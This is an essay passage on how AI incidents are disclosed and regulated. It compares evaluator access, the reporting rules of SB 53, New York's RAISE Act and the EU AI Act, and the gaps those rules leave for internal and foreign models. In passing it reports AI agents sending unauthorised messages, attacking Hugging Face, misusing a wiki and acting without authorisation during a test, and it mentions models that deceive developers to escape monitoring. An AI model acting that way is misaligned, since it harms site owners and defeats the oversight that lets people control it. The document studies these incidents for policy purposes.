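Independent evaluators could fix part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published their own report on the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack on the same day that OpenAI published its report. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI excluded the wiki from what the two organisations could investigate, and he infers from visits to the site that the company knew about it before the attack. His complaint identifies a real weakness, since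 an evaluator invited to study one incident may never hear about another. Mowshowitz concludes that companies should be required to report such events.

A company would find it harder to hide information from an evaluator who works inside it. In November, OpenAI announced a trial in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce can examine experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will look for signs that models sabotage their work or hide bad behaviour. According to Inc. Russia, however, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets.

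Fudenberg and Koh proposed embedded evaluators for a different purpose, to let each company see quickly whether its rival was still pacing. For that, the evaluator must be free to report a company's progress outside the company. An evaluator with full access who can report only to the company's own managers may still catch dangerous faults, but would not reassure a competitor.

Government testers already have some independence. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic did not control when the news came out, and it now plans to have METR review the incidents. Of the evaluators, the institute is the most like a restaurant inspector, though it relies on developers for access before release.

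### What the law requires

Three sets of rules cover much of what the leading developers must report. They differ mainly in how quickly a company must report and what happens if it doesn't.

| Rule | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
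| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all developers of these models must publish a report when they release a new one. Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary, but customers and investors could not use it to tell careful companies from careless ones.

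The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack did not kill or injure anyone, and lawyers could dispute whether it met any part of the definition. California brought its suit under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

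Europe has a similar gap. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights or property. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that these deadlines do not cover an event like the one on the German wiki, where agents misused someone else's website but did not cause the sort of damage the code covers. Such early signs are the most useful to other developers because there is still time to act on them.

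Fines vary even more than deadlines. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $1 million every 13 minutes, so California's maximum fine of $1 million for a single violation would be negligible. At the same rate, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.2 billion. Under the earlier condition for when exposure deters, only the European penalty is large enough to matter much by itself. American penalties may still deter indirectly, because a formal finding that a company broke the law would help anyone who wanted to sue it.

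The White House accord has no legal penalty. Besides controls and audits, it calls for each company's board to have a committee that oversees safety. This would make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a danger. But OpenAI's board had reportedly already received warnings about security, and nothing in the accord requires directors to act on what they hear.

SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or their managers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. It covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on an unrelated product who notices a problem may not be protected. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who works there. It also bans retaliation and allows anonymous reports, but these protections don't ensure that anyone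 acts on a report.

### Internal systems and foreign laggards

OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Laws built around products are poorly suited to such models. SB 53 requires public reports only when a developer releases a model. For models used internally, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. This goes further than most rules, but the public does not see the summaries, and an agent can do a lot in three months. OpenAI's agents took two months to go from their first unauthorised message to the Hugging Face attack.

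The EU's AI Act covers models that developers put on the European market. Its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used its best system only to build the next one could try to rely on that exclusion. Kokotajlo's worry about secret development is largely about this case.

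SB 53 would put less pressure on a small company just behind the leaders than on the leaders themselves, because its fines and its duty to publish a safety framework apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold spares start-ups a good deal of paperwork, but it also exempts well-funded developers that trail the leaders and have few customers. By the earlier arithmetic, these developers were already the hardest to deter through exposure.

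The rules are weaker still against foreign developers. A Chinese developer that sold its models in Europe would have to follow European law, and it might comply to avoid losing that market. One that sold only in China would not have to, and California's attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Moonshot's late report shows that Chinese companies sometimes disclose incidents, but no law in California, New York or the European Union could make a foreign laggard reveal a system it kept for its own use.
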